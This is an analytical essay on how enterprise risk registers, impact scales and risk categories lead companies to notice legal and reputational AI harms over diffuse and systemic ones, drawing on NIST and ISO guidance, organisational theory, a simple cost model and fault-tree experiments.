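# How corporate risk management categories shape which AI harms organisations notice

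## What a corporate risk register records

Enterprise risk management is the practice of listing, scoring and assigning all the risks to an organisation's objectives in one system. Companies and government agencies use it to compare different kinds of risk, such as a factory fire, a lawsuit and a computer break-in, and to decide which deserve money and attention. Its central document is the risk register, a table that lists each risk with its score, its owner and the measures against it. Standards bodies advise companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) in customer service, lending or hiring to include its risks in the same table.

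A chatbot may expose a customer's address, give a million people slightly wrong advice, or make the same error as rival companies' chatbots on the same day. Staff will find some of these harms easier to enter in the company's risk register than others. Which harms are recorded depends largely on who fills in the register, what its columns hold and what the company counts as a severe consequence.

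### From the first entry to the board

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into six steps. NIST adapted the steps from general models of risk management, and a company can apply them to AI as well as cybersecurity. Staff first establish what the enterprise wants to achieve, which laws bind it, and what customers, regulators and business partners expect. They then identify events that could help or impede its objectives, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and rank the events by the two together. They choose and carry out a response to each risk, then monitor the results and revise the entries as conditions change.

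Each entry has a risk owner, who is accountable for the risk, and sometimes a risk manager, who runs the response from day to day. Lawyers, human resources staff and business managers contribute when a risk affects their work, and auditors check whether the enterprise follows its own process. Senior leaders set the risk appetite, the amount and type of risk the enterprise will take in pursuit of its goals. Managers translate that into risk tolerances, which are narrower limits. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the risk appetite is for email service that runs during most of the day, and the risk tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes.

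A large company keeps many risk registers. Quinn and colleagues recommend one for every high-value system and one for every organisation within the enterprise. Staff then combine the registers, make their scores comparable and condense the result into an enterprise risk profile for senior decision-makers. US government guidance, which Quinn and colleagues quote, defines the profile as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks", as opposed to a complete inventory. So a risk that a business unit has scored low can stay in that unit's register for years without any director hearing of it. The scoring rules therefore affect whether directors hear of an AI harm at least as much as the decision to record it does.

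### One row of the table

Quinn and colleagues' template has twelve columns. Suppose a retailer runs a chatbot that can look up orders, and its staff fear that the chatbot will show one customer another's personal data. With invented figures, and scores from 1 to 5, the row might look like this.

| Column | What staff enter | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for referring to the risk | 27 |
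| Priority | Its importance relative to other entries | High |
| Description | A short scenario, from cause to result | A user words a request so that the chatbot reveals other customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Category | A theme for grouping entries | Privacy |
| Likelihood | The chance of the event before any further response | 3 |
| Impact | The consequences without any further response | 4 |
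| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 12 |
| Response type | Mitigate, accept, avoid or transfer | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of the response | $60,000 |
| Response description | What staff will do | Restrict the chatbot to the records of the customer who has logged in |
| Owner | The person accountable | Head of customer service |
| Status | The present state of the work | In progress |

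Buying insurance would count as transferring the risk. The exposure rating multiplies the likelihood and impact scores, 3 times 4, to give 12 out of a possible 25. Many companies show the same calculation as a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Because the scores are only ranks, multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order.

A register also needs a rule for scoring likelihood. Nexus SecOps' *Security Operations Risk Register Template*, an informal template for security teams, gives a 3 to an event that has happened somewhere in the industry in the past 12 months, and a 4 to one that has happened at the organisation itself in the past 24. This works tolerably for data leaks, which tend to come to light, but badly for harms that nobody has reported. If a lender's model has been turning down sound applicants for two years and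 none of them knows why, the staff have no incident to cite, and would give the risk a low likelihood on a scale like this.

Quinn and colleagues explain that consistent entries in the category column let staff group and compare risks from different registers when they assemble the enterprise's view. Their list of enterprise risk types includes compliance, financial, legal, legislative, operational, reputational and strategic risk, and they say it can easily grow to include safety, privacy and supply chains. The chatbot leak clearly fits such a list, but a slow loss of customers' ability to tell good advice from bad does not. Anyone who wants to record that loss has to put it under the nearest heading or argue for a new one.

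### What counts as a severe consequence

The 4 in the impact column comes from an impact scale, which defines in writing what counts as a minor or a severe consequence. NIST leaves the wording to each organisation, but in its guidance Quinn and colleagues write that public and private enterprises use enterprise risk management mainly to safeguard their mission, their finances (such as net revenue, capital and free cash flow) and their reputation (such as stakeholders' trust). They say boards and public officials typically weigh each significant risk by its effect on these three assets, and they encourage organisations to express risk in money wherever they can.

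A company that took this purpose literally might define a score of 2 as a loss under $100,000 and a few complaints, and a 4 as a loss of $5 million to $20 million, a fine and a week of national press coverage. To score the leak, its staff would add up the cost of notifying customers, the probable fine and the sales lost to bad press. They would not need to estimate what happens to a woman whose violent former partner learns her new address. Her injury would raise the score only if it harmed the company, through a lawsuit, a regulator's action or press coverage.

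Other guidance also describes risk by its effect on the organisation. *Managing an IT Security Risk Register, 2025 Complete Guide*, from the compliance-software company SaltyCloud, defines impact as the severity of a risk's effect "on the organization". In a companion report, NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), the scenarios that feed the enterprise register start from the possible impact of threats "on enterprise assets". In October 2026 NIST released a new draft by Witte (2026), *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, on using technology risk registers as input to the enterprise risk profile. According to NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to state technology risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms" that executives can compare with non-technical ones. The announcement's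 list of technologies includes cybersecurity and "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use in place of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*.

An executive who must divide one budget between a flood barrier and a chatbot repair needs a common unit, and money is the obvious candidate. But using a common unit makes harm to outsiders easier to overlook. The NIST definition of cybersecurity risk that Quinn and colleagues use covers adverse effects on individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as on the organisation itself, so specialists who work from it consider outsiders. By the time their entries reach the board, the risks are usually described in terms of mission, finances and reputation, and outsiders' losses count to the extent that somebody has translated them into those terms.

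These documents are advice, and a company's own scale may well be broader. The method allows a manufacturer to add a line for deaths and injuries, and a hospital would normally include one.

### Risk to objectives, risk to people

How broad a register is depends on how its keepers understand risk. Much corporate practice follows the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary standards for industry. Its risk management guidelines, ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and cover only risk that organisations face. ISO's notes on the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk*, describe an effect as a deviation from the expected, for better or worse, and add that objectives "can have different aspects and categories".

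Whether an AI harm counts as a risk in ISO's sense therefore depends on the company's objectives. If a company aims only at profit and compliance with the law, a harm that affects neither is not a risk. It becomes one if the company adopts the objective of leaving its users no worse off, and staff can then give it a row, a score and an owner in the register. ISO leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation.

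For AI, NIST starts from the harm itself. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Risk there combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and the parties who may suffer range from individuals and communities to organisations, society and the planet. (The European Union's AI Act likewise defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.) NIST sorts its examples into three groups, which the web page *Framing AI risks* sets out as text:

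- Harm to people: damage to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society.
- Harm to an organisation: damage to its operations or reputation, security breaches and monetary loss.
- Harm to an ecosystem: damage to the global financial system, to supply chains or to the natural environment.

Fines, lost sales and bad press are all harms to an organisation. A company whose impact scale lists only these covers one of NIST's three groups of AI harm and omits harm to people and harm to ecosystems.

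The two approaches differ again on residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has responded. For Quinn and colleagues, a project can go ahead if its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, so the company decides how much risk is acceptable even though other people may bear it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its AI framework, notes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities" and advises providers to document it so that users know about it.

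NIST advises companies to fold AI risks into their broader enterprise strategies and processes, and it sets no level of risk tolerance. It also concedes that using the framework will not by itself supply the right incentives. A company can therefore follow the advice, start with harm to people and ecosystems, and end up scoring the risk to its own finances and reputation. The framework's categories can also change. NIST is revising it after the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The harm from misinformation and climate change falls mostly outside any single company.

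ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have since tried to bring both views into one system. Their standard ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and lists possible sources of risk, including a lack of transparency, a complex environment and faulty hardware. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's whole AI management system, and an auditor can certify a company against them. According to the compliance adviser Cybernion (2026), 42001 requires two linked exercises: a risk assessment, which starts from the company's objectives, and an impact assessment, which looks at consequences for individuals, groups and society. The risk assessment must also cover consequences "to the organization, individuals, and societies", in the words quoted by the compliance vendor Scrut, which adds that the standard gives little detail on how to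 do this. ISO/IEC 42005 provides some of that detail for impact assessments, and the British standards body BSI (2025) says it includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

A certified company should therefore have considered and recorded the effects on people it has no dealings with. It still decides how much weight those effects get in the register compared with a probable fine.

### Four kinds of harm, as a register would score them

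Legal risk is the chance of claims, fines or compliance costs. An AI tool that ranks older job applicants lower creates legal risk because rejected applicants can sue. Reputational risk is the chance that a firm loses trust, customers or standing because of how people see an event. A chatbot that insults a grieving customer may break no law, but a screenshot of the exchange can drive customers away. Both risks fit naturally in a register because they are by definition dangers to the company, and someone on the staff, such as a lawyer or a head of communications, is already responsible for them.

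Diffuse harm spreads over many people in amounts too small or too hard to trace for most of them to complain or sue. Suppose the retailer's chatbot misstates the refund rules and a million customers lose $6 each, or $6 million in total. If one in a hundred notices and gets the money back, the company pays $60,000. On the scale above, the customers' loss would rate a 4 and the company's a 2. With a likelihood of 3, the entry scores 12 if staff count the customers' loss and 6 if they count the company's, and a 6 may be too low to reach the board.

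Systemic risk is the risk that many organisations, or a whole sector, fail together. EU law uses the term differently, for risks linked to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose most lenders in a country buy the same credit model, and a flaw in it makes them all refuse the same creditworthy borrowers in the same month. Each lender's register may show a modest loss of business, but none records the collapse in lending, because no lender's objectives cover the sector and none can see how many others bought the model.

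Which harms count as corporate risks can change. A law firm can turn a harm spread across many people into a legal risk by combining a million small claims into one suit, and a journalist can turn it into a reputational risk by reporting on it. Until then, the register gives the company little reason to look for the harm.

### The claim and its rival

This leads to a broader claim that the categories of risk management, insurance and legal advice steer companies towards AI harms that threaten the company and away from harms that are diffuse or systemic. Threats to the company include legal and reputational risk and losing ground to rivals. On this view, the categories affect which harms staff look for, measure and report. NIST lends the claim some support by warning that the development of metrics is "often an institutional endeavor" and may reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact,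 and that the people a system harms are not always its users.

The competing claim is that firms would notice even less without categories. NIST supports this claim too, since the same framework says that NIST expects risk management to prompt the teams that build and deploy AI to think more critically about context and unexpected effects. An engineer who must fill in a row of the register has to imagine a failure, describe it and find someone responsible for it. A "privacy" heading may bring to mind a leak that nobody would have thought of without it.

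Part of the disagreement is about what a company's present categories are compared with, since they may be worse than broader ones and still much better than none. But both claims would be weakened if the categories had little effect of their own. If a firm attends to lawsuits because lawsuits cost money, it will attend to them under any headings, and adding a line for harm to society would change the form but not what the firm attends to. To tell these accounts apart, it would help to know whether the same people notice different harms when they work from different lists, and whether harms that have no row in the register turn up anywhere else in the company.

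## Theories of how risk categories direct attention

Scholars of management and regulation studied what organisations notice long before companies gave customers chatbots. Four lines of research bear on AI harms. They trace failures to notice harm to the risk categories themselves, fear of blame, outside scrutiny or a wish not to know. Each implies a different result if a company added an entry to its risk register.

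### How a heading steers attention

Managers can think about only a few issues at a time. Ocasio (1997) argues in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that what a company does therefore depends on which issues they focus on. Focusing on one issue makes people less likely to notice others. What they focus on depends more on their situation than on their character, and the company's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations arise, who is present and which issues are in front of them.

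Ocasio defines issues, which include problems, opportunities and threats, as "the available repertoire of categories for making sense of the environment". The headings of a risk register are categories of this kind. They reach decision-makers through what he calls channels, such as committee meetings, quarterly reports and budget requests. A meeting held in a factory brings production problems to mind, and its agenda and length affect how much time each problem gets. The company also ranks issues by attaching pay, status and recognition to some of them, and the ranking differs between departments.

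For the retailer's chatbot, a leak of addresses has a risk category, a quarterly report and a privacy officer whose career would suffer from it. Customers' gradual loss of the ability to judge advice has none of these, so on Ocasio's account staff could miss it even if they cared about their customers. Adding a category for this harm would do little by itself if staff never discussed it in meetings and no bonus depended on it.

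The theory does not imply that companies will notice legal and reputational harms in particular. A company that paid its managers according to how well its customers fared would direct their attention to customers' losses. But Ocasio traces a company's categories partly to its industry and the wider culture, which suggests that firms using the same templates will tend to miss the same harms.

Ocasio's most direct evidence concerns individuals. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues varied the amount of litter in parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. A small cue can therefore direct attention, but the finding may not carry over to a corporate risk committee. Ocasio offers a set of mechanisms, not a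 full theory of how firms behave.

The scores in a risk register can steer attention as much as its headings. In *Valuing what you risk and risking what you value*, a review of research on risk, Jarzabkowski, Unger and Meissner (2025) argue that metrics make some things visible as risky and hide others. They discuss Topal's (2009) study of a public inquiry into a new oil well. Local people feared leaks of deadly gas, but the inquiry relied on risk metrics that favoured legal and scientific evidence for the economic benefits of drilling. The danger had been noticed, but it was neglected when experts decided what counted as evidence. Jarzabkowski and colleagues also cite Lane and Quack (1999), who compared how British and German banks judged loans to small businesses. The banks' measures reflected the values of each country's economic system, and small firms could get credit more easily in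 Germany.

### The risk of being blamed

Ocasio does not explain why so many registers lean towards harms to the company itself. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers a reason in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). The primary risk in an audit is that a client's accounts are materially wrong. Auditors had also come to worry about a secondary risk, that they would lose money or reputation themselves when something went wrong. Power thinks the same shift has happened among insurers, professions and government agencies, whose job is to handle dangers on behalf of other people but who increasingly manage their own exposure to blame.

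Each step in this direction can be sensible for the person who takes it. In one of Power's examples, university teachers write blander references for students than they used to, and employers find them of little use. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a longer disclaimer under every answer, which would make the manager responsible less likely to be blamed but would not change the quality of the advice.

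The growth of reputational risk follows from this. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, at sea, which was the least harmful option for the environment according to calculations. Campaigners organised boycotts of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and Shell lost money. Accountants had usually judged whether a loss was material, meaning large enough to matter, by its financial size. Power observes that reputation reverses this, because the press or the courts can amplify a trivial event into a serious one.

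If Power is right, companies will rank AI harms more by the chance of blame than by the amount of damage. A rude chatbot remark that someone can screenshot will get more attention than a small error repeated across a million answers. Staff will also work on keeping records that show they followed procedure. But Power also expects concern for reputation to spread, because almost anything might damage it, and this could lead companies to look for more kinds of harm. A company that worries about every possible headline has a reason to check its chatbot's advice, at least as far as a journalist might. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) later described reputational risk as a pervasive logic of "organizational attention", which brings the argument close to Ocasio's.

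Power's evidence is deliberately limited. He started from old accountancy magazines that he was about to throw away, and called his observations impressionistic. He illustrates the shift towards secondary risk but doesn't measure it. He also accepts that the distinction between primary and secondary risk can be artificial for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation. An AI company that depends on its users' trust, for example, may protect its reputation by preventing harm. Power replies that people inside such organisations still suffer personally when they are blamed, which gives them a reason to be defensive.

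### Scrutiny and new kinds of failure

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, make a similar distinction for regulators between societal risks, which threaten members of the public and their environment, and institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its rules and methods. The theory describes a loop, although some readers take risk colonisation to mean simply that institutional risks crowd out societal ones. Politicians and the public demand that regulators be more open and accountable, and this exposes the limits of what any regulator can do. Regulators respond by describing their work in terms of risk, and so admit in advance that some failures will happen. Managing the threat to themselves then changes how they see the dangers to society, and the cycle begins again.

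*Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) explains that closer scrutiny forces organisations to record their failures and anticipate others, and that they define new categories of failure in the process. State agencies, for example, came to treat probation supervision and child welfare as matters of risk management when the public held them to account for mistakes. Where scrutiny is weak, failures can go undetected for years, as when nobody enforced the controls against mad cow disease in British abattoirs in the early 1990s.

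Applied to companies, the theory implies that a company will give a diffuse AI harm its own risk category once outsiders can hold it responsible for that harm, and that the category will describe the part of the harm outsiders can check. This extrapolates from a theory about bodies whose task is to protect the public. A retailer has no such task, so it has less reason to take up society's risks. The outcome is disputed even for regulators. Merkelsen (2018) argues in *Institutional Risk* that regulators increasingly shield their institutions from criticism, and calls the resulting spiral pathological.

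Categories may also influence attention less than any of these theories suggests. In *The risk organisation*, Huber and Rothstein (2013) studied how the British environment ministry and English universities introduced risk management. Its promoters hoped it would challenge old habits, but staff reinterpreted it to fit what they already did, and it tended to reinforce existing practice. If companies do the same with AI, staff will mostly use a new category to record concerns they already had.

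### Reasons not to look

Staff who could measure a harm may also choose not to because they would rather not know about it, which is called deliberate ignorance. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that ignorance of a project's difficulties can be useful, because planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. When a "Hiding Hand" keeps the difficulties out of view, good projects get started that a thorough risk assessment would have stopped.

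Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, reply that Hirschman had timid public officials in mind and that many organisations have the opposite problem. In the 1990s, managers at the US space agency NASA celebrated risk-taking, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared because engineers had used English units instead of the metric units NASA required. A company hurrying to release an AI product before its rivals is probably more like JPL than like Hirschman's officials.

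Not knowing about a risk can also protect people who might otherwise have to act on it. Anette Mikes, then at Harvard Business School, conducted 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005, and 53 more at five others between 2006 and 2010. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) reports that risk officers at four of the seven banks built their work around measurement. At two of these, which she calls Bank A and Bank B, the officers left the directors to deal with whatever they could not measure, including worst-case scenarios and systemic problems. After both banks suffered significant losses in the credit crisis, the officers cited this division of work to explain why the losses were not their failure, and one said of the decisions involved, "it's not my job".

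This shows that ignorance was convenient, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose it. The officers had technical reasons for their boundary before the crisis, and may have believed in them. Deliberate ignorance is hard to establish from interviews, because people who practise it have little reason to admit it. A clearer sign would be a pattern of staff leaving a harm unmeasured when measuring it would cost little and the likely finding would be expensive for the organisation. Adding a heading for the harm to the risk register would not help in such a case, because the staff already suspect what they would find.

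Kaplan and Mikes consider identifying risks a lesser challenge than acting on them. In the man-made disasters they studied, they repeatedly found that operators and managers had early warnings, which individual bias and organisational barriers kept them from acting on. But a disaster eventually attracts investigators who search for the warnings, while few people go back to look for a harm that nobody reported. Their finding may therefore hold better for spacecraft accidents than for small overcharges.

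### A simple model

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the cost of a harm falls on the company. Let p be the probability of an event in a given year, H the harm it does to everyone, valued in money, and q the share that returns to the company as claims, fines or lost business. The expected harm to everyone is p × H, and the company's expected cost is p × H × q.

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a company's chatbot has a 50% chance of inventing a criminal record for a named businessman. This would do £200,000 of damage, and he could sue for all of it. The company's AI billing tool is certain to make an error that costs 400,000 customers £2 each, but the company would bear only 2% of the loss because few customers would notice and complain.

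| Case | p | H | q | Expected harm to everyone | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamatory answer | 0.5 | £200,000 | 1 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Billing error | 1 | £800,000 | 0.02 | £800,000 | £16,000 |
| Billing error after press coverage | 1 | £800,000 | 1.5 | £800,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Billing error at 1,000 firms | 1 | £800 million | 0.02 | £800 million | £16,000 each |

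The billing error causes eight times as much expected harm as the defamatory answer but costs the company less than a sixth as much. A manager who ranked the two by cost to the company would deal with the defamation first, and would turn down a £50,000 repair to the billing tool that would save customers £800,000. The billing error would rank first only if more than 12.5% of the customers' loss came back to the company as a cost.

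Press coverage can push q above 1. If a newspaper reports the billing error, the company may refund the full £800,000 and lose another £400,000 in profit from customers who leave, which makes q 1.5. Something like this happened to Shell, whose losses from the boycott did not depend on how much damage the disposal would have done. With the figures above, even a 7% or so chance that a newspaper reports the billing error would make it the costlier of the two harms for the company. Managers who disagree about which harm matters more may only disagree about how likely a journalist is to find out. But q falls when the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

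If 1,000 firms use the same faulty model, customers lose £800 million, but each firm's register still shows £16,000. The registers would total £16 million, a fiftieth of the harm. The share of the harm that comes back to each firm may also fall, because a customer who wants to leave finds the same error at the next company. However, a regulator is more likely to notice a fault that affects a whole sector.

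The model can also be used to calculate how much a company saves through deliberate ignorance. Suppose that investigating the billing error would give the company a list of the people affected, and that it would then have to repay half of them. The investigation would raise q from 0.02 to 0.5 and the cost from £16,000 to £400,000. Unless a journalist or regulator is likely to discover the error anyway, the company saves £384,000 by not investigating.

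A company that knew all three figures would rank harms the same way whatever headings its risk register used, so incentives alone can lead it to neglect diffuse and systemic harms. Categories can matter because staff have to guess at the figures, and whether the register has a heading for a harm can affect whether they make a guess at all.

### What a category gives a danger

Defenders of categories argue that organisations do little about a danger nobody is responsible for. If someone had entered the billing error, it would have an owner and a score, even at £16,000. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, describe how this works at Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company. Its chief risk officer runs dozens of workshops a year in which employees from every level vote anonymously, on a scale of 1 to 5, on the impact and likelihood of each risk and the strength of existing controls.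 They then discuss the results, agree on a map of the risks and name an owner for each major one.

The company allocates hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mainly to projects that reduce risk efficiently, and managers must defend their proposals in front of colleagues. A manager who hides a danger therefore gets no money to deal with it. This reverses the incentive in the model, where finding a harm could only cost the company more. But the process works because the company wants the risk reduced, and managers would still have little reason to fund a repair whose benefits went to people outside the company.

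Organisations can also use risk categories to decide how much money to set aside before anything goes wrong. After its failures, JPL gave a board of independent experts authority over the reserves for each part of a mission. The reserve is 10% to 20% for a small extension of an earlier design and 50% to 75% for an entirely new component. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that could not afford the reserve. A company could similarly hold back more money for AI uses that nobody has tried.

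Managers who work through a list of objectives can discover risks that nobody had in mind. The Indian technology company Infosys aimed to win very large clients. When managers asked what might go wrong with that goal, they realised that the default of one such client could hurt the whole company, and they began to track large clients' creditworthiness. Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary also identifies risks under each of its objectives. In one quarter it listed 13 risks to "improve company image", of which it judged one critical, and 11 to "satisfy the customer's expectations", of which it judged four critical. Companies that use this method can therefore give weight to customers if they have made them a goal. They could still miss losses that customers never notice, because such losses would not lower customers' satisfaction.

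Kaplan and Mikes also warn that when companies manage "reputation risk", "IT risk" and "supply chain risk" in separate groups, they scatter information and responsibility, and staff stop discussing how the risks interact. A chatbot failure can fall under several of these labels at once. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *Novel Risks*, accept that routine risk management often prevents companies from recognising dangers that nobody has seen before. Kaplan and Leonard (2020), in a paper of the same name, add that it can delude managers into thinking they have dealt with the risks. This is a substantial concession from people who advocate risk management, and it is relevant to AI because many AI harms are new.

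Mikes's case studies of banks suggest that much depends on who uses the categories. At one bank, which she calls Goethebank, risk officers sorted risks into market, credit and operational risk like their peers elsewhere, but treated the numbers only as signs of a trend. The chief risk officer set the agenda for a monthly meeting of the board's risk committee, where he could raise strategic dangers that had no number. In the insurance division, committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. Staff at Fraser Bank, by contrast, believed in measurement and gradually brought tax and computer risks into a system that had once covered only financial ones. Both banks widened what their boards heard about, Goethebank by discussing risks outside the categories and Fraser Bank by extending the categories.

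Hall, Mikes and Millo (*How do risk managers become influential?*) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years and examined how they adapt their tools and build personal connections with decision-makers. A harm may reach the board because a respected risk officer mentions it, whether or not the risk register lists it. These studies provide little evidence about harm to outsiders. The officers Mikes studied mainly raised dangers to their own banks, and she relied largely on what they told her.

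### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers could use the billing error to test whether headings have an effect of their own. They could describe the same tool to several groups of staff, with the same facts about who would complain, and give one group a register with the heading "small losses to many customers" and the others a register with the usual headings. If the first group lists the error more often, the headings have an effect. If the groups list it equally often, the share returned to the firm is the simpler explanation.

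Another group should get no list, because the two views lead to the most different predictions for it. People who think that categories narrow attention would expect this group to find more diffuse harms than staff given the usual headings, while defenders of categories would expect it to do worst.

The timing of real companies' responses would be evidence of what directs their attention. When a court ruling or a new law makes a harm more expensive, some firms may begin to measure it before anyone revises the risk register, which would suggest that they respond to cost. Others may ignore it for years until a template includes it, which would suggest that the categories direct their attention. Power's account implies a third pattern, in which companies start to record a harm just after a rival's scandal, whether or not their own systems have the same fault.

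Researchers could also study how staff use a new heading after a company adds it to its risk register. For example, staff might fill a heading for harm to society with entries that never get a budget or reach the board. The heading would have changed what they recorded, but the impact scale would still have determined what they did about it.

The last place to look for the billing error is outside the register, in complaint logs, engineers' messages and customer service notes. If it appears there, somebody noticed it and the company's procedures filtered it out. If it appears nowhere, perhaps nobody thought of it, or somebody preferred not to check. Evidence that somebody preferred not to check would be a manager refusing to pay for a proposed measurement of the customers' losses.

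## Experiments on lists, fault trees and risk matrices

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran an early version of the billing-error test, using a car that would not start, to see whether people notice that a list of possible causes is incomplete. They published the experiment in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats its figures.

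### A tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The experiment's tree showed why a car might fail to start and delay its driver by at least a minute. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused.

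Some of the students saw a pruned tree with only three of the six main branches. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students who allowed fully for the gaps would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated that share from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics.

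| Who judged the tree | Branches missing | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

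When a fault tree for a car that won't start left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, students' estimates for "all other problems" rose only from 7.8% to 14%, when they should have risen sixfold. Students assigned most of the missing share to the branches still shown. Their estimate for the battery, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics' results were somewhat better than that description suggests. They moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students with the same pruned tree, but the groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

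In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. If the same holds for risk registers, a board reading an incomplete one may underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge its parts, and a row marked "other" would do little to correct this.

The 1978 study also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. NIST's list of enterprise risk types has separate headings for compliance, legal and legislative risk, but none for harm to the public. This suggests that people would give the three legal headings more weight in total than one heading covering all three.

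### Why the missing share does not move

Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, each implying a different remedy. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of them. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show (an availability effect). They may find the categories ambiguous and put a missing cause under a remaining branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree and assume that anything left out is unimportant.

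Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad problem. Ambiguity about where causes belonged added to the problem when a tree's designers could not remove that ambiguity, but credibility explained none of the effect. A prompt that brings the missing harms to mind would therefore help more than a warning that the register may be incomplete. Ambiguity is probably common in AI registers, since staff could file a chatbot's bad refund advice under IT, customer service or compliance.

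*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers a different account, based on five studies, in which people first give every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. They would start from about 14% each with seven categories and 25% each with four. This implies that adding a heading raises the weight of whatever is under it, whether or not it deserves more. A company that adds a heading for harm to society would correct one distortion, but would create others if it also added one for every department's main concern. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered replication of an earlier experiment on the same effect, broadly supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

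In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned list, but they still did not fully adjust for the pruning. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* also found a smaller bias in people with more knowledge, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Few people have long experience of AI harms, so companies may be less protected from this bias than a garage would be.

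### What comes to mind without a list

Even if categories narrow attention, removing the list would leave people relying on memory, which has its own gaps. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They usually knew which were the most and least common. But they rated accidents as deadly as diseases, which kill about 15 times as many people, and thought murder killed more people than diabetes. The causes they overestimated were dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form.

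The pattern matched news coverage. In two American newspapers over a year, articles about accidents outnumbered articles about diseases by more than three to one. People's estimates also rose with the number of deaths the papers reported, even after the researchers controlled for the true frequencies. Slovic and colleagues caution that readers' interests may shape the news as well as being shaped by it.

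Staff with a blank page might therefore think of the AI harms that have made headlines, which are often the ones that embarrass a company. A £2 overcharge has much in common with the causes of death that people underestimate. Slovic and colleagues also list ways in which technical experts overlook danger, two of which resemble diffuse and systemic harm. People had long known that coal power led to mining accidents but were slow to discover the damage from acid rain. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Both examples are anecdotes chosen to illustrate the point, but neither oversight can be blamed on a list of corporate risks, because none existed.

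### How a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order

Once staff notice a harm, they have to score it, and the scoring can go wrong even when their estimates are right. Suppose a company puts all losses between £1m and £10m in one impact band, and two of its likelihood bands meet at 40%. One risk has a 39% chance of losing £9.9m, an expected loss of £3.86m. Another has a 41% chance of losing £1.1m, an expected loss of £0.45m. Both get the same impact score, but the second gets a higher likelihood score, so it ranks above the first even though the first has more than eight times the expected loss.

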